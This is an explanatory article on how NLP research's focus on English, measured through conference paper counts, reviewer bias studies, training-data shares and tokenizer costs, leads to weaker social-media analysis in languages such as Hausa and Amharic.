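# The English-centric focus of NLP research and its consequences for social computing

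## Why social media analysis depends on language research

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. It has produced spellcheckers, voice assistants, translation programs and the programs that look for hate speech on large platforms. The world has more than 7,000 languages, but NLP researchers have studied English far more than any other.

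Social computing, a field neighbouring NLP, studies and builds systems in which people interact online, and much of it involves analysing what those people post. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) surveys projects that used posts to follow attitudes to mask-wearing during the Covid-19 pandemic, spot signs of depression and find reports of human rights abuses. Such work relies on NLP tools, so any imbalance in NLP is likely to appear in social computing too.

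### From word lists to pretrained models

Social computing researchers used to interpret posts by hand, count words from ready-made dictionaries, or train a classifier from scratch. A classifier is a model that assigns each text to a category, such as "request for help" or "hateful". Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, use a spam filter to explain training from scratch. An engineer collected emails, marked each one as spam or not, trained an algorithm on some of them and tested it on the rest. Spam worded unlike any of the marked emails had a good chance of getting through.

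Language models changed this. A language model is trained to predict text. After "the river has burst its", for example, it should give "banks" a high probability and "trousers" a very low one. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labels because the text already contains the answers, so developers can use billions of words. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand posts that people have marked as asking for help or not. Verma, Mujumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Language Disparity in Online Content Classification with Multimodal Learning*, credit the success of language models in social computing to combining a vast amount of raw text with a moderate amount of labelled text.

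A language therefore needs both raw text and labelled text. Newer large models can often classify posts from a written instruction alone, without labelled examples, but they still need raw text in the language. If a model's pretraining included very little Hausa, a clear instruction won't make up for that.

### "Low-resource" means little data, not few speakers

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text, labelled data and software exists for it. Nicholas and Bhatia sort the world's languages this way, using Joshi and colleagues' 2020 count of datasets.

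| Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | English | 1 | 1.1 billion |
| High | Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish | 6 | 2.7 billion |
| Medium | Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese | Dozens | 2.7 billion |
| Low | Amharic, Haitian Creole, Swahili, Tigrinya | Hundreds | 0.5 billion |
| Extremely low | Bora, Dahalo, Warlpiri | Thousands | 1.1 billion |

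The bottom row has as many speakers as the top one.

Hausa, a West African language, has little text data for its number of speakers. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of speakers at 80 to 100 million. Its count by subject of the Hausa text it found comes to about seven million words, or roughly one word for every dozen speakers. By comparison, BERT, an English model that Google released in 2018 and that social computing researchers have often fine-tuned, was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words.

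The count of seven million is low because it leaves out a web crawl of unstated size and about 230 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a Nigerian forum. Adjovi and colleagues did not check how much of either is Hausa. But even if all the forum text were Hausa, BERT would still have had more than ten times as much training text. Adjovi and colleagues call Hausa "mid-resource" because they are comparing it with Fongbe, a language of Benin with about two million speakers and some 170,000 words of text.

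Researchers use the term "low-resource language" loosely. Nigatu and colleagues, in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), analysed 150 papers on such languages and found no agreed definition, though lack of data was the most common criterion. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that applied the term to Bengali, Arabic and even Chinese, and argues that text exists for any language with millions of speakers, so researchers should stop complaining and collect it.

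That is probably fair for news and books, but less so for the informal posts that social computing needs. Ajayi, Umwari and colleagues (2025), in *Language Diversity*, gathered five years of posts from a Reddit forum about Yoruba, which has over 50 million speakers. They got 629 posts, 87% of which were mostly in English. They found plenty of comments in local languages under news outlets' Facebook posts, so people do write these languages online, but not always where researchers can easily collect the text.

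The imbalance persists in 2026. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a World Bank data story, that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages made up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of over four billion non-English web documents that developers use for pretraining. Every model they compared also averaged lower across 14 African languages than in English. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, scored 81 out of 100 in English and 67 in the African languages.

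### What one post has to get through

Suppose a river floods a town in northern Nigeria. A woman on a roof with two children posts in Hausa that the water is still rising, names her street and asks for a boat. Thousands of others are posting too. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) cites a peak of 16,000 tweets a minute during one natural disaster. At three seconds per message, keeping up would take 800 people reading without a break. So relief organisations need software that sorts the messages, which it does in stages.

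Social media analysis starts with collecting posts that contain certain words or carry coordinates inside a certain area. Imran and colleagues put the share of crisis messages with machine-readable coordinates at only 2%, so collection depends mostly on keywords. Keyword lists miss posts even in English. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) warns that they catch only a fraction of the tweets about a disaster. A list with "flood", "rescue" and "help" on it will not match *ambaliya* or *taimako*, the Hausa words for flood and help. If the list includes the name of the town, it might still match a Hausa post that mentions the town, because people mostly write Hausa in Latin letters. Amharic has its own script, so a post in Amharic would not match even the place name unless someone had added it in that script.

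Adding local words is difficult. *AfriHate* (2025), a hate speech dataset in African languages, collected tweets by keyword and location, but people in one place speak several languages, and the same keyword can belong to more than one of them.

Next the system has to identify the language of each post so it can send the post to the right classifier or translator, or discard it if the system only handles English. This is nearly a solved problem for clean text. Ajayi and colleagues ran three tools on news articles in Yoruba, Kinyarwanda and Amharic, and the tools named the right language for 91% to 100% of them. Social media is harder. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight tools in *DIVERS-Bench*, and the F1 score (explained below) of one of the two best overall fell from 94.1 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences to 59.2 on tweets. Scores for low-resource languages were often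 under 30. Much of this is because some tools don't cover those languages at all, and the two tools with the widest coverage did much better. But *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) points out that no one can yet consistently identify most of the world's languages in writing.

Nearly all of these tools fail on sentences that mix two languages. Ojo and colleagues tested ten language pairs, and for most pairs the tools identified both languages correctly in almost no sentences. The best result was 16%, for Basque mixed with Spanish. They did not test large language models, but Ajayi and colleagues tested one, Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled 97.6% of the posts in a Rwandan Reddit forum as English. Those labels were mostly accurate, because the model had been told to name the dominant language and almost all of those posts were mostly English. This is still a problem for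 a rescuer, because one label covers the whole post and the part about the boat may be in the other language.

Classifiers then sort the posts. *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which one classifier decides whether a post is informative and another sorts the informative posts by type of need. If the developers fine-tuned both on English, they have to either translate Hausa posts first or use a multilingual model, meaning one trained on text in many languages. Either way, the first classifier can mislabel an informative Hausa post as "not informative".

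A post that passes screening may still be ranked too low for anyone to look at it. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) tests language models on crisis translation and urgency assessment, and finds that results vary by language and are very poor for Ganda and Tigrinya.

A person eventually reads the results, usually on a dashboard with a list and a map. To put the post on the map, software has to extract the street name from the Hausa text and find it in a database of places. The person then has to read Hausa or trust a translation, and people miss things in any language. *On Identifying Hashtags in Disaster Twitter Data* (2020) cites an estimate that first responders missed more than 5,200 rescue requests on social media during Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017. So even software with a perfect score in Hausa would not guarantee the woman a boat,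 and English speakers have no such guarantee either.

Content moderation works similarly, except that the platform already holds every post and can skip the keyword search. The process may end with a human moderator.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers mostly measure the classification stage, using three numbers. In an invented example, a system has collected 1,000 posts, 100 of which ask for help. Classifiers A and B each flag 100 posts, and 70 of A's flags are correct, compared with 47 of B's.

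Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are requests for help. Recall is the share of the real requests that the classifier flags. For classifier A both are 70 out of 100, and for classifier B both are 47 out of 100. F1 combines the two by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.70 for classifier A and 0.47 for classifier B. Classifier A misses 30 requests and classifier B misses 53. If each post comes from a different person, classifier B misses 23 more people. Rescuers relying on it would also follow 53 false leads instead of 30.

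Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most posts don't ask for help. It makes the two classifiers look similar, with A labeling 94% of the 1,000 posts correctly and B 89.4%. A program that never flagged anything would label about 90% correctly, beating classifier B without finding anyone who asked for help. The harmonic mean, F1, also gives a low score to a program that flags everything. Flagging all 1,000 posts would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of only 0.18.

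Classifiers with the same F1 score can make very different errors. If 100 posts are relevant, a classifier that flags 200 posts and is right about 90 has an F1 of 0.60, as does one that flags 50 and is right about 45. The second raises far fewer false alarms but finds only half as many relevant posts. During a flood, most people would accept the extra false alarms, but in moderation a false alarm can lead a platform to delete a harmless post. When a task has several categories, researchers often average their F1 scores, and the average may not reveal poor performance on a rare category.

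None of these numbers account for posts the system never collected. Suppose 200 people had asked for help and the keyword search had picked up only 100 of their posts. Classifier A would still score 0.70, but it would have found 70 of the 200 people.

### From research habit to unequal service

Verma and colleagues warned that if classifiers detect less in Spanish tweets than in English ones, humanitarian help in a crisis could become unequal. They put this as a possibility. What they measured, in an experiment with six languages, was the classifiers and not the help. The broader claim is that a habit of researchers, working mostly on English, ends up as worse service for people who write in other languages. For that to be true, all of the following have to hold:

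1. Researchers really do concentrate on English, by enough to matter.
2. That concentration is what makes models weaker in other languages. The rival explanations are that the tests are poor (bad translations, for example) or that some languages are harder for any model.
3. The weakness shows up in the jobs social computing does, on posts that people actually wrote, and it persists in current models.
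4. Platforms and relief organisations depend on these models, and don't have enough speakers of the language on hand to catch what the software misses.
5. The missed posts would have made a difference. If the woman on the roof had also phoned her brother, and he was already on his way with a boat, the classifier's mistake cost her nothing.

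## How the dominance of English has been counted

Since 2009, researchers have measured the dominance of English in NLP by recording which languages the data in conference papers are in. Most of these counts cover the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the best-known conference in the field. Their figures for English range from 55% to 90%. English is far ahead of the second most common language in every count, but much of the spread comes from differences in how people counted.

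### Three early surveys

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, reviewed the studies at ACL 2008 and found that 63% used English. German and Chinese came next, with 4% each. At the 2009 meeting of ACL's European chapter, she found that 55% used English and 7% used German. Sabrina Mielke later surveyed ACL meetings between 2004 and 2016 and put English at 87% for the same 2008 meeting.

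Bender compared the surveys in a 2019 essay for The Gradient, an online magazine, and explained that she had calculated percentages of studies, whereas Mielke had calculated percentages of papers. If a conference has ten papers that all test on English, and five of them also test on German, then English appears in 100% of the papers and German in 50%. If each pairing of a paper with a language counts as one study, there are fifteen studies, and English accounts for 67% of them.

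Counting studies instead of papers can't fully explain why Bender's figures are lower than Mielke's. If English made up 87% of papers and 63% of studies, there were about 1.4 studies per paper. Mielke's 16% for Chinese should then fall to about 12% in Bender's count, but Bender found 4%. Unless Bender counted some papers as several English studies, the two must also have used different criteria for counting a paper as work on Chinese.

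Mielke's figures are at least comparable with each other. English appeared in 87% of ACL papers in 2004, 87% in 2008, 86% in 2012 and 90% in 2016, so its share did not fall overall in those twelve years. Their weakness is that a paper on English and nineteen other languages counts the same as a paper on English alone.

In *Languages at ACL this year* (2015), Robert Munro counted the languages in about 300 abstracts from the conference, held that year in Beijing. Four crowdworkers read each abstract and listed its languages. Munro took the most common answer, and someone with a PhD in NLP settled about ten disputed cases. A paper on several languages was divided equally among them, so a study of 100 languages added a hundredth of a paper to the count for Kaqchikel, a Mayan language. Chinese accounted for 5% of the papers, compared with 15% of the world's speakers.

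According to Munro's post, 81% of the papers didn't state their language, and Munro had to infer from the content that they were about English only. These inferences were probably nearly all correct, but they mean that most of the count relies on Munro's reading rather than on what the papers state. Bender's table gives English 75% in this survey, which conflicts with the 81% because papers on English alone can't outnumber all papers on English.

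### The Bender Rule

A program that counts papers by searching for the names of languages will find the papers on German but miss many of the papers on English, because those papers don't name the language.

Around 2009, many researchers argued that a system with no hand-written grammar was "language independent", meaning it would work on any language given the data. Bender replied in a workshop paper that nobody could know this from tests on English. Researchers who keep adjusting their systems to do better on English test sets may be fitting those systems to English. For instance, English puts spaces between words, while Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't, and a method can depend on those spaces without anyone noticing.

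In a longer version in 2011, Bender added a list of dos and don'ts, including one to state the language of study "even if it's English". Few researchers followed this advice. In November 2018 she was still finding papers that presented English datasets without naming the language, and she complained on Twitter that "natural language" is not a synonym for "English". The following spring, four other researchers, including Munro, independently began referring to the "Bender Rule" or "Bender clauses". By June 2019 the rule had taken its present form: always name the language you're working on.

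Bender called naming the language studied the bare minimum. It tells readers that a method was tested on English, when they might otherwise assume the result applies to language in general. It doesn't add research on other languages, such as Hausa. *The Gradient* essay shows how ingrained the habit of leaving English unnamed is. Researchers call one famous collection of parsed English sentences "the Penn Treebank", although there is also a Penn Chinese Treebank and a Penn Arabic Treebank.

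### Six classes of language

Another way to measure the imbalance is to count the data available in each language. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) measured labelled data by counting each language's datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium in the United States and the European Language Resources Association. They measured unlabelled text by counting its Wikipedia pages. They plotted the languages on these two axes and divided the plot into six regions. Nicholas and Bhatia's table of resource levels, given earlier, is a simplified version of the result.

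| Class | Name | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Winners | Abundant text and labelled data | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | As much text as class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion |
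| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch and Somali. Dutch has 29 million native speakers, two million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in the catalogues. Somali has 18 million native speakers but only 5,500 articles and 2 items.

The method is crude in places. It counts a dataset as one item whether it holds a thousand sentences or ten million. Joshi and colleagues chose this because tasks need such different amounts of data (millions of sentence pairs for translation, perhaps 100,000 examples for question answering) that adding up examples would also mislead. They left out datasets that are in neither catalogue. The six classes, including the Left-Behinds, cover only 2,485 of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

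Some languages seem misplaced. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the classes, gives Slovene as an example of class 0. Slovene is the national language of an EU country and has plenty of text online, so its placement is probably due to an error in matching names between the catalogues and Wikipedia. The classes are a reasonable guide to the overall pattern, but any single language's class is worth checking before relying on it.

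Joshi and colleagues also used the classes to examine Bender's worry about untested features of language. In a database of how languages differ in grammar and sound, they counted 1,139 possible values across 192 features. Of those values, 549 occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of the 53 languages in higher classes. A method tested on all 53 would still be untested on nearly half of the recorded values.

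Finally, they looked at which languages are mentioned in more than 44,000 papers from ACL and other NLP conferences, journals and workshops. For each venue, they ranked languages by the number of papers that mention them and took the harmonic mean of the ranks in each class. At ACL the average rank is 3 for class 5, 20 for class 4, 63 for class 3, 157 for class 2, 372 for class 1 and 725 for class 0. Seven languages in the first seven places would average 2.7, so the seven languages of class 5, the Winners, are close to the best possible average. Smaller languages mostly rank higher at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), where researchers present datasets. Class 2 averages 104 there instead of 157, though class 0 ranks no higher than at ACL.

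To follow the spread of languages over time they used entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of language mentions at a conference in a given year is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is one language's share of all the mentions and the sum runs over all languages. If every mention is of English, H is 0. If four languages share the mentions equally, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose markedly at ACL, LREC and two other large conferences in the 2010s.

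Some of that is probably progress, but a paper can mention a language without studying it. Authors also name languages they hope to try next, or languages that other people have worked on. Papers that study English without naming it push the entropy up too, because they make English's share of the mentions look smaller than it should be.

### How often papers leave the language out

In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) measured how often NLP articles name the language they study. They collected 13,931 articles, 7,262 from ACL (1979–2020) and 6,669 from LREC (2000–2020), and one author annotated 970 of them by hand. An article counted as naming its language if it did so anywhere, even once on the last page.

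About 90% of the LREC articles named the language they studied, compared with 55% of the ACL articles. Another 13% of the ACL articles were theoretical or otherwise had no particular language to name. The remaining 32% should have named a language but didn't, compared with 8% at LREC.

To cover the other 13,000 articles, Ducel and colleagues first tried a program that searches for about 500 language names. On the ACL articles they had annotated by hand, its precision was only 73%. In more than a quarter of the articles where the program found a name, the authors had not named the language they were studying. This result directly tests counting by mentions, and it suggests some caution about Joshi and colleagues' conference rankings. Ducel and colleagues then trained a classifier to judge whether a sentence names the language of study or only mentions a language, which raised precision to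 86%.

According to the classifier, the share of ACL articles that named the language they studied stayed roughly flat over four decades, at between 50% and 60% in almost every year. The share rose in 2020, the year after Bender's essay, but one year's rise is not enough evidence that the essay caused it.

Ducel and colleagues looked at articles that did not name the language they studied. Where they could identify the language from the dataset used, it was always English. Counting only the languages that articles name therefore understates how much research is on English. At LREC, German is the most frequently named language, and English accounts for less than 16% of mentions. At ACL, Ducel and colleagues expected Chinese to overtake English in mentions within a few years, which would not by itself mean that more people were studying Chinese than English.

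The hand annotation is also not fully reliable. Three colleagues re-annotated 73 of the articles, including some chosen because they were hard, and agreed with the main annotator on 63% to 83% of them. This disagreement is far too small to explain the gap between the two conferences.

### Recent figures, and why they don't make a trend

*Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) classified by hand the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021 and found that almost 70% evaluated only on English. The most recent count, by Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), is much larger. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify the language studied in 7,906 papers from ACL, EMNLP and related conferences between 2023 and 2025, based on each paper's title, abstract and reviews.

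Gemini classed 6,152 of the papers, or 78%, as English only. Another 903 covered several named languages, 333 were multilingual but did not list the languages, and 168 involved no human language. The remaining 350 papers, 4.4% of the total, were about a single language other than English. Of these, 178 were about Chinese, and the rest made up about 2% of all the papers.

Papers that don't name the language they study are a problem here too, but in this count they can cause English to be overcounted rather than undercounted. Barkhordar and colleagues instructed the model to assume English when a paper names no language and uses well-known English benchmarks. That rule is sensible given how Ducel and colleagues' unnamed cases turned out, but it will sometimes be wrong. The model labelled 93 of 100 papers exactly as the researchers had, but it marked as English the two that involved no human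 language. The sample also consists mostly of accepted papers, because few reviews of rejected papers are public. If reviewers are harder on work in other languages, the share of English among submissions was lower than 78%. Including LREC, which isn't in the sample, would also have lowered the figure.

| Count | Papers from | English | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mielke | ACL 2004, 2008, 2012, 2016 | 87%, 87%, 86%, 90% | Papers that use English, alone or with others |
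| Bender | ACL 2008 | 63% | Studies |
| Bender | European ACL 2009 | 55% | Studies |
| Munro | ACL 2015 | 81% | Papers that name no language, presumed English only |
| *Square One Bias in NLP* | ACL 2021 talks | Almost 70% | Papers that evaluate only on English |
| Barkhordar and colleagues | Several conferences, 2023–2025 | 78% | Papers classed as English only |

The apparent fall in English's share from 90% in 2016 to 70% in 2021, and its later rise to 78%, may not be real. Mielke's 90% includes papers that test on English and other languages, while the later figures count only papers that test on English alone. On Mielke's definition, the share for 2023 to 2025 would be between 78% (if none of the multilingual papers included English) and 93% (if all of them did), so English's share may have fallen, held steady or risen slightly since 2016. The difference between 70% and 78% is just as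 hard to interpret, because people classified one set of papers and a language model classified the other, and the papers came from different conferences.

By any of these definitions, most papers at the main NLP conferences use English, and since 2021 roughly 70% to 80% have used only English.

### Whether reviewers keep English the default

Bender's essay also suggests why the figure stays so high. Reviewers treat work on another language as "language specific", and so as less important than the same work on English. Authors who want to publish therefore choose English. ACL's reviewing guidelines tell reviewers not to mark a paper down merely for testing on a language other than English, which suggests that some do.

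Barkhordar and colleagues tried to measure reviewers' bias about the languages a paper studies. They judge each comment against what the paper's authors set out to do. For example, a reviewer of a paper about Korean might object that the authors should have tested Japanese as well. Barkhordar and colleagues consider the objection fair if the authors claimed that their method works across languages, but biased if the authors claimed only that it works for Korean. They also count bias in a paper's favor, as when a reviewer writes that "more work in low-resource languages is always good" and doesn't discuss the methods.

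At least three NLP researchers labelled each of 529 passages from real reviews. They found 73 cases of negative bias, 17 of positive bias and 439 of neither. Barkhordar and colleagues then tested six language models on these passages. The best, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.87 averaged over the three labels, and they ran it over 15,645 reviews.

| Papers on | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Negative | Positive |
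|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 (0.37%) | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 676 | 100 (14.79%) | 71 | 31 |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 (4.18%) | 51 | 31 |
| Unnamed languages, "multilingual" | 595 | 2 (0.34%) | 1 | 1 |

Bias was 40 times more common in reviews of papers on a language other than English. Of those reviews, 85% had no bias and 10.5% had negative bias. A paper usually gets about three reviews, so if bias occurs independently in each, more than one in four of these papers would get at least one negatively biased review.

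The negative comments come in four kinds. The shares below are given first for the hand-labelled passages, then for the comments the model found in all the reviews.

| The reviewer | Hand-labelled | English papers | Papers on one other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands results in languages the paper never claimed to cover | 62% | 93% | 65% |
| Plays down the paper's impact because of its language | 16% | 2% | 19% |
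| Asks the authors to justify their choice of language | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Treats English results as the standard of proof | 9% | 0% | 10% |

"Why restricting it to Sanskrit?" is an example of asking for a justification.

The factor of 40 is partly due to counting comments that reviewers could hardly make about an English paper. They can't complain that it lacks results in English, and they seldom praise a paper just for choosing English. (Both of the positive comments on English papers were about dialects.) Without the positive comments, the rates are 0.35% for English papers and 10.5% for the others, a factor of 30. The demand for more languages is the only complaint that reviewers could easily make about either sort of paper. By the shares in the table, it comes to about 40 comments in 12,125 reviews of English papers (0.33%) and 45 in 676 reviews of the others (6.7%), a factor of 20.

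A factor of 20 would still be enormous, but the rule for flagging these demands is a bigger problem. Barkhordar and colleagues told the model to flag a demand for more languages only if the title and abstract explicitly limit the paper to particular languages, and otherwise to count it as fair criticism. A paper on Korean will nearly always name the language, but a paper on English often won't, so the model won't flag a reviewer's demand for more languages in such a paper.

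How much this matters depends on how many English papers explicitly limit themselves to English. If one in twenty does, the 40 flagged comments belong to about 600 reviews instead of 12,125, which is a rate of about 6.6%, and the gap disappears. If one in ten does, the rate for papers on other languages is still twice as high. Nobody has counted, but one in ten seems plausible, since 81% of ACL papers in 2015 named no language. There is also no count of how often reviewers ask each kind of paper for more languages, whether or not the request is fair.

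Barkhordar and colleagues themselves raise another concern, that papers on other languages may more often be of a type that attracts these comments. Negative bias appears in 2.19% of reviews of papers that present datasets and in 0.66% of reviews of papers that present models. This seems a smaller problem, because if type were all that mattered, no mix of papers could have a rate much above 2%, and the rate for papers on a single language other than English is 10.5%.

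The strongest remaining evidence is the comments that papers on English hardly ever receive. About 24 of the 676 reviews, or one in 28, played down the paper's impact because of its language, questioned the choice of language or asked for results on English as proof. This fits the feedback loop Bender described, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to keep English's share at 78%. Most of these papers were accepted anyway, and nobody has measured how many authors switched to English, or never tried another language, because they expected this kind of review.

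### Counts of social computing research

These figures are all for NLP. In social computing, the closest thing to a language count is a count of countries. *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) covers papers from 2018 to 2022 at the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), where researchers present studies of platforms such as Twitter and Reddit. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a term psychologists coined to describe the people who take part in most of their experiments.

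Of the 420 ICWSM papers that Septiandri and colleagues could analyse, 37% used data only from Western countries, 12% used data only from non-Western countries, and the remaining half used both. ICWSM therefore looks much more international than two related conferences, CHI (on how people interact with computers) and FAccT (on fairness in computing), where 76% and 84% of papers use only Western data.

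Much of that half is guesswork. In 181 of the 420 papers, the authors didn't say which country their users were in. Septiandri and colleagues substituted the platform's worldwide users, so a paper on unspecified Twitter accounts was counted as covering many countries. Nearly any paper treated this way would land in the mixed group. If all 181 did, 157 of the 239 papers with a known country (66%) are purely Western. Septiandri and colleagues note that the papers with known countries lean more Western, and they didn't think this changed their main conclusions, but it does make the contrast with CHI and FAccT much weaker. The Bender Rule was a response to the same problem with unstated languages, and Septiandri and colleagues propose a similar remedy, that ICWSM ask authors to state where their subjects come from.

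Even with the gaps filled in that generous way, the United States accounts for 45% of the data, India for 6% and Japan for 5%. The United States' share of the data is about ten times its share of the world's population, while India's is about a third of its population share.

Countries are a rough stand-in for languages. A study of German tweets counts as Western, a study of Indian influencers who post in English counts as non-Western, and the American data presumably include some Spanish. So social computing still has no figure comparable to the 78% for NLP. The country figures make a strong lean towards English very likely, but they don't measure it.

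### The growth of research on African languages

The best evidence that NLP's focus on English is changing comes from Africa, which has more than 2,000 languages. For *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), Belay, Hussen and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers, and ACL's archive for the names of 517 African languages, 54 countries and several African research groups. The search returned 36,494 candidates. The researchers used two language models to pick out likely papers, checked 2,281 of these by hand and kept 1,902.

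Belay and colleagues found 21 papers by 78 authors from 2006, and 287 papers by 1,103 authors from 2024. Growth was steady until 2019 and fast afterwards. They credit grassroots groups such as Masakhane, whose members build datasets for their own languages, and the arrival of multilingual models that researchers could adapt with little data. Groups like Masakhane set out to fix the kind of neglect that Joshi and colleagues described in 2020, when they named Igbo, a Nigerian language with millions of speakers, as one that no research community seemed to be concentrating on.

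NLP as a whole was growing quickly too. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts 290 ACL papers in 2006 and 2,284 in 2024. That is about an eightfold increase, while African-language research grew almost fourteenfold. The African share therefore seems to have risen, although one conference is a rough measure of a whole field and 21 papers is a small base for measuring growth.

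African-language papers are still a small share of NLP research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 74,225 papers in ACL's archive from 2018 to June 2026. The 1,902 African-language papers would make up 2.6% of that total if all of them had appeared there in those years, but not all did. Belay and colleagues also found that most of the institutions with the largest output are outside Africa, as are most of the main funders. The top two funders are the US National Science Foundation and Google, followed by South Africa's National Research Foundation.

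The search missed some work, though probably not much. Belay and colleagues tested it on 50 papers they had picked by hand from various publishers, and it had found 94% of them. It relied on English titles and abstracts, and couldn't find papers that neither database lists. Belay and colleagues add that many African universities reward journal articles over conference papers, so researchers there have good reason not to submit to ACL. Most counts of English cover only ACL papers, so they leave out work that these researchers publish elsewhere.

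## How a model comes to work worse outside English

Models do worse outside English for four main reasons. Developers have less text in other languages for pretraining. Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes, split most other languages into more pieces than English. What a model learns from English helps it less in languages unlike English. And most languages have few labelled examples and few tests, so developers may not notice when a model fails. Researchers' focus on English can explain only some of this, because researchers don't decide which languages people use on the web.

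### The supply of text

Mahler and colleagues attribute nearly half of web addresses to English, which is close to the English share of the text that developers can collect. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, lists languages' shares of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily for pretraining.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
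|---|---|---|
| English | Over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% |

Czech has about 65 times as much text per speaker as Arabic. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001% of the archive, so it holds roughly 400,000 times as much English as Fijian.

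Developers can adjust these proportions. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes small models for classifying text, pretrained on English and 45 other languages. English made up 47.5% of the first training stage. The developers divided the rest in proportion to the square root of the amount of text available in each language, so a language with 100 times as much text as another got only 10 times the share. Even so, Russian got 4.7% and Yiddish 0.05%. Russian's share was 94 times Yiddish's, which implies that the developers had nearly 9,000 times as much Russian text. Raising Yiddish's share much further would mean training the model on the same pages repeatedly.

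Other developers stay closer to the web's proportions. The training mix in *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, is 36.9% English web pages and 33.4% text in 30 other languages. The rest is mathematics and code. The mix contains 266 times as many bytes of Russian as of Tamil. Because a Tamil character takes three bytes to store and a Russian one takes two, it contains about 400 times as many Russian characters as Tamil ones.

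The quality of training data also varies by language. Apertus, an open Swiss model, was trained on web text in 1,811 languages. Its developers filtered this text for quality and toxicity in only the 20 languages with the most data, because the volume drops so quickly after that (*Apertus*, 2025). Text in the other languages was used without these filters. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that web text in low-resource languages is often badly translated or even nonsensical, or else comes mostly from religious texts and Wikipedia. A model trained mostly on scripture in a language has had few examples of how people write in that language when they are frightened and typing on a phone.

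### How tokenizers make other languages longer

Developers build most tokenizers by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. OpenAI's o200k_base, which it has used since GPT-4o, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 pieces.

If the sample of text used to build a tokenizer is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens. An Amharic word may never occur often enough to become one, so the tokenizer leaves it in fragments. These can be smaller than a single character, because each character in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes up three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

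Suppose a flood warning is 20 tokens long in English. The table below estimates its length in other languages, using average token ratios for the o200k_base tokenizer. The last column shows how much content fits in the context window (the text a model can process at once), compared with English.

| Language and script | Ratio to English | Tokens | Content that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Latin | 1.00 | 20 | 100% |
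| Hindi, Devanagari | 1.57 | 31 | 64% |
| Amharic, Ethiopic | 7.36 | 147 | 14% |
| Bambara, N'Ko | 8.92 | 178 | 11% |

The Hindi ratio is from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), which compares the tokens in translations of the same sentences. The Amharic and N'Ko ratios are from *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026). The Amharic ratio is probably too high because Somide divides tokens per Amharic word by tokens per English word, even though a single Amharic word can be a whole sentence, such as *ewedihalehu* ("I love you"). If the Amharic translations use a quarter fewer words than the English, the real ratio is about 5.5, which is still far worse than the Hindi ratio.

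Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so these ratios multiply the bill. Somide calculates the cost of running a chatbot that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 of output. On GPT-5 it would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic.

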